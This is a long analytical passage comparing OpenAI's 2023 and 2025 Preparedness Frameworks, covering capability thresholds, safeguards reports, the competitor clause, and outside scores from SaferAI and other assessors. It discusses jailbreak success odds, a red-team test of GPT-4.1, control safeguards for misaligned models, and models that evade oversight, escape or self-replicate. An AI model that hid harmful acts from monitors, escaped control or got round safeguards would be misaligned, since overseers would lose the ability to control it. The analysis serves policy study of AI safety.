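The clearest tightening is in the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under the first part of the beta's definition, a model had to develop working exploits of every severity for "all software projects" without human help. Read literally, that part would exclude a model that could break into most of the world's critical infrastructure. Version 2 requires such exploits only for many hardened critical systems. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold.

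The High threshold is harder to compare. "Reasonably hardened" targets are presumably easier than hardened ones, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell exactly what counts as a bottleneck. Stein-Perlman also objected in ailabwatch that the examples all involve automation, although AI might make human hackers far more productive before it could replace them. The beta covered that case by rating a model Medium if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity on key tasks. But a Medium rating did not require OpenAI to do anything, so dropping the measure only removed information.

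#### AI research and replication

OpenAI split its old category of model autonomy, kept a threshold only for AI research, and raised the Critical level substantially. In the 2023 beta, a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computation needed for training. Version 2 still refers to fully automated research, but defines it as either a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold increase in speed. A model that could do everything a good human researcher does, without being better or much faster, would have been Critical under the beta but might not be under version 2.

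OpenAI measures the fivefold increase in generations of models, and gives the progress from o1 to o3 as an example of one generation. A model is Critical if it causes that much progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have produced about three new generations (13 weeks divided by 4) before it could confirm that the first had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and the superhuman scientist a leading one, so it evidently hopes to notice earlier. Anthropic's highest threshold for AI research requires only that the pace of progress double, although the two companies measure pace differently.

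The new High threshold depends on a model's effect across the whole company, whereas the beta's depended only on whether the model could complete certain tasks. The new threshold is probably harder to reach, and outsiders cannot check whether a model has reached it, because only OpenAI knows how productive its researchers were in 2024. Still, ailabwatch did not think the threshold was too high, since models below it would not be frightening in this respect.

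OpenAI no longer has a threshold for models that copy themselves or escape. It said the accounts of how this could cause severe harm were not yet mature enough. It did have tests for some of the necessary steps, though, such as renting a computer with a powerful chip or setting up another language model on a server. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 occasionally passed the automatic grading on the full tasks, but staff who checked the work found major parts missing.

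OpenAI now covers some of the danger from escape under cybersecurity, noting that a model able to get around its sandboxing and monitoring could compromise OpenAI's control of every other risk. But between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all removed the threshold at which self-replication alone would have required stronger safeguards, though Anthropic kept a checkpoint and OpenAI kept a research programme.

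### The end of Low and Medium

OpenAI removed the two lower levels because they had played no operational part in its work. This is largely true, since the beta let the company release a model whether it was rated Low or Medium. But the distinction let readers of OpenAI's safety reports see at a glance how the models were changing. The table combines the ratings for o1, Deep Research and GPT-4.5 with those in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*.

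| Model | Persuasion | Weapons | Cybersecurity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Deep Research, February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

Deep Research was the first model to reach Medium in cybersecurity. Without web access, it solved 47 percent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, while GPT-4.5 solved 2 percent. Under version 2, both would have been classed as below High, and a reader would have to find and interpret the scores to see that Deep Research was far more capable. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating new models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Update*. A reader who knows only that earlier models were below High cannot tell how gradually OpenAI's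 models reached that level.

The old levels could also hide important changes. OpenAI gave both o1 and Deep Research the same Medium rating for weapons. In December it wrote that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, but in the written summary in late February it said it thought they were close to doing so.

OpenAI still promises to publish information about its capability tests when it releases a major model, though it may redact or summarise the results. The promise covers only the Tracked Categories, so OpenAI can stop publishing scores for persuasion and self-replication without violating its framework.

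## OpenAI's 2025 framework: safeguards, testing and the clause on competitors

In version 2, OpenAI also rewrote what it must do once a model crosses a threshold, how it tests for that, and when it may relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. Much of the criticism in April 2025 was about this last change. The changes to testing and outside checks were less dramatic, but they applied to every later launch.

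### From a score to a judgement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required a post-mitigation score (a model's grade with safeguards in place) of Medium or below to release a model and High or below to develop it further. In January 2025 OpenAI applied these limits to o3-mini, which it rated Medium. OpenAI (2025) restated both limits in an update for the Paris summit, less than ten weeks before replacing them.

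Under Version 2, OpenAI grades only what a model can do without safeguards and gives no post-mitigation score. It then assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Safeguards for a model rated High must meet that standard before deployment, and those for a model rated Critical must also meet it during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt development of any such model until it had.

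Both versions of the framework let OpenAI release a dangerous model once its safeguards are sufficient. The 2025 version changed how the company decides whether they are. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones. This overstates the change, because the old limit applied to a model with its safeguards, while the new grade describes a model without them.

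Both versions of the framework would class a model as High if, without safeguards, it could guide someone with basic training in biology through making a known pathogen.

Under the beta, OpenAI would tighten security around the model, perhaps by limiting access to a short list of staff. It would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and testers would then repeat the biology tests on the protected version. If the model refused most of the questions, its score would fall to Medium or lower and OpenAI could release it.

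Under version 2, staff would first list the plausible ways the model could contribute to an attack. A user might find a jailbreak or spread a dangerous request over many accounts, or a thief might steal the weights. For each route, staff would choose safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and a pass mark. They might record how much effort expert attackers need to find a jailbreak, how long OpenAI takes to fix one, and how many accounts an attacker can open without being noticed. OpenAI might also reserve the most sensitive answers for laboratories whose identity it has checked. Staff put all of this in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision.

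The new procedure is a better way to find weak safeguards. OpenAI's change log called the old reruns a "flawed approach", and ailabwatch explained that safeguards mostly work when someone asks a dangerous question directly, but users can get around them with a jailbreak. A protected model that refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests would do very well on a rerun of the tests, but an attacker who tries 100 different phrasings, each with an independent 1 percent chance of working, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The beta did call for tests of the "worst known case" on protected models, which could have included jailbreaks, so OpenAI could have repaired the old method instead of dropping it.

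The disadvantage of version 2 is that it sets no fixed standard. Under the beta, a model that still gave novices meaningful help with a weapon with safeguards in place was rated High, and OpenAI could not release it. Now staff set the pass marks for each deployment, and OpenAI calls its lists of safeguards illustrative. ailabwatch objected that "sufficiently minimize" would fit any dangerous model. It also questioned OpenAI's possible use of the number of jailbreaks found in past deployments as evidence. That number is a poor guide to what a skilled team could do to a new model, and it would be useful mainly if the danger came from a hundred teams rather than one.

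As written, version 2 is stricter for Critical models. Under the beta, OpenAI could keep developing such a model if safeguards lowered its score to High, and it could always continue work that made the model safer. The halt in version 2 has neither exception, but OpenAI can end it by writing the missing standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was updating it in August 2026.

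The beta also called for earlier action. In one of its two worked scenarios, a new prompting technique leads staff to forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. OpenAI then stops the training until it has safeguards in place. Version 2 still requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical, but it appears to require a halt only once the model has reached that level.

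### Fewer fixed dates for testing

| Matter | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Method | Tests include models fine-tuned for a particular misuse | Automated tests for every covered model; "deep dives" if the advisory group asks for them |
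| Outside checks on testing | Independent third parties "will" audit tests and safeguards | Third parties test if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and they are available |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | "Deprioritized" |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, leadership and board | Reports on each covered deployment, to the advisory group |
| Misaligned models | One sentence, about Critical models | A set of possible safeguards, clearly required only for High cybersecurity models in large-scale internal use |

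If OpenAI trained a model with sixteen times the effective compute of its predecessor, the beta would have called for about four rounds of testing during training, one for each doubling. Version 2 might require only one, just before release. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning now produce better models without as much extra training, so it releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up. That doesn't justify dropping the old trigger, because a model can become dangerous during a long training run, when someone could already steal its weights.

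The new scope is wider in one respect, which ailabwatch welcomed. It covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI systems can do. It also covers old models if OpenAI changes their conditions of use, for instance by letting customers fine-tune them.

OpenAI sets in advance the score on its automated tests at which a model may have reached a threshold. If a model stays below that score, the advisory group may conclude that it isn't High and end the assessment. The group can also ask for a deep dive, which might involve human experts, outside evaluators or studies in a biology laboratory.

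OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out. ailabwatch replied that testing is meant to find an upper bound, which a company can get by adding a safety buffer. If better tools could add 15 points, a model that scores 60 isn't safely below a warning score of 70. OpenAI promised to take this uncertainty into account, but it set no buffer. ailabwatch also thought the framework's beta version was better on forecasting, because OpenAI planned then to predict when models would reach a threshold and to prepare safeguards in time.

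### Adler's complaint about fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Goldman and Kahn quote him as writing that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. He was milder in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, where he accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary and thought it better to delete a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. But he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped this one.

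The texts support his claim. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for the particular misuse it was worried about. Such tests show what a determined attacker could achieve by training a model further, for instance on laboratory protocols. In version 2, OpenAI adjusts its testing to the access it expects attackers to have, and it gives a release of the weights as its example of when to fine-tune. The change log mentions "a range of techniques" for drawing out a model's abilities, but not the removal of the earlier promise.

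The practical effect of this is less clear. Adler wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions, and that there was limited evidence it had done so. ailabwatch said OpenAI had ignored the promise. That may be too strong, because OpenAI reported some custom fine-tuning in its 2024 tests of GPT-4o.

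OpenAI later carried out such tests on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether an attacker could bring it up to High in biology or cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. The review was a real but narrow outside check, and it concerned an open-weight release, the kind for which version 2 still mentions fine-tuning.

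A footnote in version 2 covers models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes, distils or compresses to make products. If the original model was below High, the new one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. This is sensible for a smaller copy of an existing model, which will usually be weaker. But a model fine-tuned for chemistry may well be stronger in the area that matters, and the usual way to find out is to test it.

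### The missing report on GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same week as version 2, without the system card, or safety report, that had accompanied models such as o1 and GPT-4.5. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When CyberScoop asked about its policy, a spokesperson cited version 2's scope rule, which covers deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that an existing Safeguards Report does not address. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 post in which OpenAI limited its safety testing commitments to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier.

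The company had described the model rather differently to customers. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, it wrote that GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4o "across the board" and called it a leading model for coding. The results in that post give some support to both descriptions:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
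| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.1 was the best of these models at software work, a skill that matters for both cyberattacks and AI research. It was well behind OpenAI's reasoning models in science and mathematics, so it was not the company's most capable model overall. OpenAI also planned to withdraw GPT-4.5, which had a system card, because GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important tasks and much cheaper.

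SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, set up a financial advice chatbot with eleven security rules and tested it on over 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI got better results after rewriting the instructions from scratch, which took four to five hours. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, expected many businesses to move to GPT-4.1 without doing that work, because OpenAI had presented it as a successor to GPT-4o.

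These results are a good reason to publish a safety report, but they don't show that OpenAI broke its framework, because the framework covers harms as severe as mass casualties and a chatbot that strays from financial advice is far less serious. OpenAI was probably also right that GPT-4.1 didn't reach the framework's thresholds. Its next models, o3 and o4-mini, were the first released with a system card under version 2, and OpenAI found that neither reached High in any Tracked Category. GPT-4.1 was weaker in science than the older reasoning models, so it is unlikely to have reached High in biology.

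OpenAI promised to publish results for "major deployments" in version 2 of its framework, and for each "frontier model release" in its announcement. The company decides what both terms mean, so it can release a widely used model without publishing results and still keep its promise. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. In May, OpenAI opened a web page with what it described as a subset of its safety results, including some for GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

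### Audits, drills and the board

Under the beta, independent auditors were supposed to reproduce OpenAI's results or review its methods. In version 2, third parties test a model or its safeguards only if OpenAI decides the deployment warrants it, and the advisory group "may opt" to hear from independent experts. ailabwatch called the new terms weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment.

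OpenAI makes a firmer promise of outside checking for its security than for its capability tests. For High models, it requires that third-party auditors regularly validate its security, and it promises to summarise key results publicly, but ailabwatch wanted more detail, such as which attackers OpenAI expects to stop and whether hired experts tried and failed to break in.

OpenAI also gave up its yearly safety drills, in which staff would rehearse a fast-moving emergency, and said that continuous red-teaming was a more durable approach. Red-teaming can show whether a filter fails, but the beta's drills were partly meant to show how the organisation would respond under "the pressures of our business or our culture". Attacking a filter can't show, for example, whether an executive would cancel a launch that the company had already announced, if necessary.

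The governance changes mostly reduced what the board receives automatically. Under the beta, the board received a monthly report on risks and appropriate documentation of decisions without having to ask, and OpenAI's leadership consulted it when appointing the advisory group. Version 2 drops the monthly report, the consultation and the phrase about not having to ask. The board's safety committee can still demand reports, and the board can still reverse a decision. Staff also gained the right to request a summary of test results and recommendations, and OpenAI promised to investigate reported breaches of the framework.

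OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under the 2025 framework, as The Decoder noted, but this was also true of the beta. In both versions, leadership may decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". ailabwatch did not expect the group, the committee or the board to object successfully if leadership wanted to go ahead.

### Models that work against the company

Version 2 tightens the rules on misaligned models. The beta's only requirement was dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start a dangerous task unless someone told it to. OpenAI now also considers what a High model might do inside the company, before any customer has access. It lists five claims that could justify relying on such a model:

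- The model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own.
- It has good values and applies them in new situations.
- It follows instructions, and the instructions rule out serious harm.
- People and other AI systems watch its actions and stop harmful ones.
- It lacks the access it would need, for example to the internet or to passwords.

OpenAI needs only one of these claims for each plausible way the model could cause severe harm. ailabwatch thought the new part was much better than the beta's single sentence but was very worried about the claims on values and instructions, because OpenAI would support them largely by watching how models behave. A model acting to evade oversight could behave well nearly all the time. If it did something harmful once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 1 percent chance of catching it, while the company could expect about ten such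 acts over ten million tasks of real work.

The claims about monitoring and access are easier to test because a red team can act as a hostile model and try to get something harmful past the defences. Google DeepMind had proposed a similar exercise two months earlier.

The misalignment safeguards are clearly mandatory only when OpenAI makes large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity. A model that is High in AI self-improvement requires only security controls, which mainly guard against theft. Yet such a model would be helping to build its own successors, and if it were misaligned, it could do a lot of damage there without being stolen. ailabwatch wanted the misalignment safeguards to cover this category too. OpenAI listed a report on misalignment as a "potential response" if a model can act alone for long periods and is High in any Tracked Category, but did not commit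 to one.

### What the clause on competitors permits

The beta had no competitor clause. In version 2, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards in that capability area only if it meets three conditions:

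1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information to back this up.

Critics attacked the line in OpenAI's announcement that said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn quoted that sentence but not the next one, which gave the conditions. They also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. They were right that the clause covers Critical capability, but it applies only if the rival also lacked comparable safeguards. The clause does not exempt OpenAI from safeguards, nor does it explicitly exempt the company from the halt on Critical models.

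In another respect, the press coverage was too kind. The announcement refers only to a rival that *releases* a dangerous system, but the framework requires only that the rival *develop* one. OpenAI could therefore invoke the clause over a model that the public cannot use. Such a model would add little to the danger from ordinary misuse, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm its safeguards.

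OpenAI also takes rivals into account outside the clause. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary launch, one of the four factors it weighs is the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. The group could therefore find weaker safeguards sufficient because a dangerous model is already on the market, without OpenAI declaring an adjustment or having to meet the three conditions. OpenAI may have intended the baseline to matter only when it uses the clause, but it didn't write that limit into the framework.

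### Two companies that each think the other is careless

The third condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom. It works if everyone measures safeguards the same way, because then only one of two companies can be less careful than the other, and the more careful one can relax its safeguards only to just above its competitor's level.

Suppose instead that two companies protect equally dangerous biology models in different ways. Company A has excellent filters but sells to almost anyone. Company B has weaker filters but checks most customers' identities. The figures below are invented.

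| | A: jailbreaks blocked | A: customers checked | B: jailbreaks blocked | B: customers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| After one adjustment each | 85% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| After many adjustments | 81% | 20% | 80% | 21% |

Company A judges safeguards by their resistance to jailbreaks, so it considers B careless and loosens its own filters, which had been annoying legitimate biologists. Company B judges them by who gets access, so it considers A careless and checks fewer customers. Both announce the changes and publish their figures, and each still leads on the measure it trusts. Each can also argue that it has barely increased the overall risk, since an attacker could always have gone to the other company. They can repeat this until A has lost most of its advantage in filtering and B nearly all of its advantage in checking customers.

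OpenAI could have prevented this by promising to stay ahead of its rival on every kind of safeguard. That promise would have stopped both companies in the example from making even their first adjustments. OpenAI could also have let an outside body make the comparison. Under the clause as written, OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careless and whether its own safeguards are still better. It doesn't have to name the rival, which might dispute the comparison if named.

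### The case for the clause

The argument for a competitor clause is that safeguards sometimes stop protecting anyone. If a company publishes the weights of a model that will help novices make a pathogen, an attacker can use that model whatever OpenAI does. Refusals by OpenAI's models would then mostly inconvenience researchers and doctors. If OpenAI keeps expensive safeguards even then, it may also lose customers to the company that published the weights.

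ailabwatch, otherwise a harsh critic of OpenAI, thought the clause was good. The reviewer did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival but preferred a promise to announce the change and share evidence to no promise at all. The clause might also make it cheaper for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, if that day comes. And ailabwatch thought the framework too weak to constrain OpenAI much in any case, so the exception cost little.

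Others saw it as an invitation to lower standards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone", and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". In two posts that April, Adler called for a minimum testing period and minimum safety practices for frontier AI, rather than reliance on companies to compete over safety.

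Marcus and Tegmark did not address the three conditions, which do rule out simply copying a careless rival. But the argument for the clause works only when the rival's model is as capable as OpenAI's, as easy to get and impossible to withdraw, and the clause also covers other cases. If the rival's model is weaker, or if its developer can soon switch it off, OpenAI's safeguards still matter. OpenAI set no deadline for reviewing an adjustment and did not say whether it would restore its safeguards if the rival withdrew the model.

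The argument also applies mainly to misuse by people. An attacker needs only one unprotected model, so a second may add little risk. But each misaligned model is a separate source of danger. If two companies each run a model with an independent 1 percent chance of escaping their control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent, and the first company's risk doesn't justify the second's. OpenAI nevertheless applied the clause to all three Tracked Categories, including AI self-improvement. It would have to rely on the condition about overall risk to rule out cases where a second model adds to the danger.

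### What was new in OpenAI's version

OpenAI was not the first company to make room for a careless competitor, but its terms differed from those of the others.

| Framework | What triggers a change | What the company may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is likely to cause imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help in the defence | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case publicly |
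| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 to 2.2 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, FSF 2.0 | Other companies do not adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own protocols | Nothing specific |
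| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools, which may include rivals' models, already make the harm possible | Treat the harm as no longer new, or its model as not uniquely dangerous | Nothing specific to competitors |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards in that area | Avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |

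Anthropic's biggest loosening came between the first two versions of its framework. The first let it relax its safeguards in an extreme case, when a rogue state was on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second extended this to the more ordinary case of a competitor with weaker safeguards that had crossed the capability threshold or was about to. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small by then.

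OpenAI's clause added a minimum level of safeguards. Anthropic could cut its safeguards to the level of the careless developer's or below, provided that it was open about the risk and lobbied for regulation, whereas OpenAI had to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's and offer evidence that it had. But OpenAI did not promise to ask any government to deal with the danger, which METR had considered essential to such an exception in 2023 and which might be the only way to stop the rival. A clause that combined Anthropic's duty to lobby with OpenAI's minimum would be stricter than either.

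The two companies also differ from Meta in what a competitor's release can change. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can change the safeguards a High biology model needs but not its High classification. At Meta, the same release could change the classification, and the company would have no adjustment to announce.

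## How outside assessors scored the frameworks

Comparing clauses shows what a company changed, but not whether its framework became stricter overall. Several groups have tried to answer that question by scoring the frameworks. Most compared companies at a single point in time, and only a few of their scores compare two versions of one company's framework on the same scale.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

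The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, the French nonprofit that criticised Anthropic's version 2.0. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gave quotations and reasons for each score. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and traces how they could cause harm. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements trigger a response. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

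On each criterion, a framework scores 0 percent if it never mentions the matter and 100 percent if it is exemplary, with five possible scores in between. Firm promises earn more than phrases like "may consider". On outside audits, for example, G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent for promising yearly external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75 percent because its yearly reviews cover only procedure. OpenAI scored 50 percent because it requires outsiders to validate its security but not to check whether it follows its framework. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for mentioning that it might involve outside experts.

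| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (RSP 2.2) | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI (version 2) | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind (FSF 3.0) | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI (August 2025) | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
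| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria describe what older industries do after decades of practice. The last row of the table gives a fairer standard, which is the score a company would get if it copied the best clause that any of the twelve had published on each criterion. That score is three times the median. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best clause came from outside the five leading developers. NVIDIA scored 75 percent on risk culture, partly for holding regular safety drills, which OpenAI had given up in April 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with less capable models may find such promises easier to publish because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

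Nearly all the companies did badly on the same few criteria. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent. Nine companies scored 0 for looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet, and none scored above 10 percent. OpenAI would have done better on this criterion with its beta framework, which provided for a standing search for such dangers. OpenAI later deleted that provision. Ailabwatch said the company had ignored it, but anyone who grades only the text still has to count the deletion as a loss.

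The ranking also depends on the weights. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead with an average of 33 percent to Anthropic's 29, and G42 would fall from third place to behind Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework, which may partly explain why the framework fits SaferAI's criteria comparatively well.

### Scores before and after a revision

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that xAI came last. SaferAI graded companies out of 5, and all of them were far from the "strong" range above 4, according to its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. By the next round, in July 2025, it had switched to the 65 criteria and a percentage scale, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

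SaferAI gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower scores in July 2025 than in October 2024, but it had also changed what it graded, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the revised frameworks were weaker. In the first round it counted every public document, including research papers and safety reports on individual models. After that it counted only the frameworks. A company with a lot of published research and a vague framework would lose marks under the new rule even if its framework stayed the same. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, gave a similar explanation for Google's low score, saying that the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

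The scores from July and December 2025 are easier to compare, because SaferAI used the same 65 criteria for both.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | New framework in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | No |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | Version 2.0 replaced by 3.0 |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | Draft replaced by final version |

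Anthropic and Meta each lost a point, although Stelling and colleagues recorded new frameworks only from Google DeepMind and xAI. We therefore can't infer anything from a one-point difference, and not much more from xAI's two-point loss.

The scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals. xAI lost marks because its draft had promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind lost marks for defining its Critical Capability Levels less precisely, saying less about how it would monitor its safeguards after release, and no longer naming the internal councils that approve its plans. Its total didn't change, probably because it gained marks on other criteria. With version 3.0 it became the only company of the twelve to cover all four risk areas that SaferAI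 looks for, including manipulation.

Stelling and colleagues made one of their deductions because version 3.0 lets Google DeepMind justify a release by pointing to how little risk it adds to that from competitors' models. They wrote that version 2.0 had no such provision. That is right for release decisions, but version 2.0 already let the company adjust its security levels when widely available models had similar abilities, so the idea of taking other models into account was not new.

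The two most debated revisions, Anthropic's in October 2024 and OpenAI's in April 2025, both came before the July ratings, so the two comparable rounds can't show whether those revisions raised or lowered the scores.

### Sorting OpenAI's clauses by their force

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what version 2 of OpenAI's framework makes possible for the people who have to use it, rather than scoring it. The team included researchers at the Australian National University, MIT FutureTech and Vanderbilt University.

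The method borrows the idea of an affordance, which is a use that an object makes possible for a particular person in a particular setting. A football can be used for a game, but only by someone who can play and has others to play with. The method sorts affordances by how strongly they constrain the user. An object may *demand* or *refuse* an action, leaving the user no way around it. It may *request*, *encourage* or *discourage* an action, which leaves the user a choice, or simply *allow* it. The method also considers conditions such as whether the person knows about the option, has the skill to use it, and has the standing in their institution to do so.

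For example, OpenAI writes that its leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The analyst first picks a person or body this sentence affects and an action it bears on. The sentence *allows* the chief executive to go ahead without a risk evaluation, because it neither pushes the chief executive to do so nor prevents it. If the analyst instead picks the advisory group and the action of blocking the chief executive's decision, the sentence *refuses* that action, because the group has no way to do this under the framework.

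The analyst then checks whether another clause restores the balance. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Coggins and colleagues classify this as a *request* for oversight rather than a demand, because nothing requires the board to act. They add that OpenAI's board failed when it tried to hold the chief executive to account in 2023. They also object that the chief executive helps lead the safety committee, but they cite OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's first members, which doesn't show who led it when version 2 came out.

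They repeated this for other clauses and found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of a few risks and demands none. Of 24 risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from the research literature, the framework requests some evaluation in three, requests some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18. They also found that it encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. They concluded that it does not guarantee any mitigation practice.

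The finding about the chief executive is well supported. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later reached the same view and recommended that OpenAI stop allowing its leadership to override the advisory group.

The finding about Medium models is weaker. It rests on OpenAI's removal of the Low and Medium levels, after which models below High need no extra safeguards. On the researchers' own scale, this allows a release but does not encourage one.

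The conclusion that nothing is guaranteed rests mostly on the general argument that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and so cannot force anyone to do anything. This is true, but it would also be true of the strictest voluntary framework imaginable. The researchers also apply the argument unevenly. If a PDF file cannot bind the chief executive, it is not obvious how it can deny the advisory group anything. One answer is that the chief executive has the power to enforce that denial, while few people can enforce a demand against the chief executive. But then the force comes more from the company's structure than from the wording. The researchers' tables of clauses also omit OpenAI's plainest promise, which is not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. That promise would have been the best test of the method because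 it comes closest to a demand.

Coggins and colleagues analysed only version 2 of OpenAI's framework, so they did not measure change. Their categories would give the same result for the 2023 beta on the point the researchers stress most, because OpenAI's leadership could already decide without the advisory group. The result would differ for the clause on competitors, which the beta did not have. The researchers classify this clause in one place as encouraging OpenAI to tolerate more danger and in another as allowing it to. "Allow" fits better, because OpenAI wrote that it "could" adjust its safeguards, and only on three conditions.

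### Which elements spread from company to company

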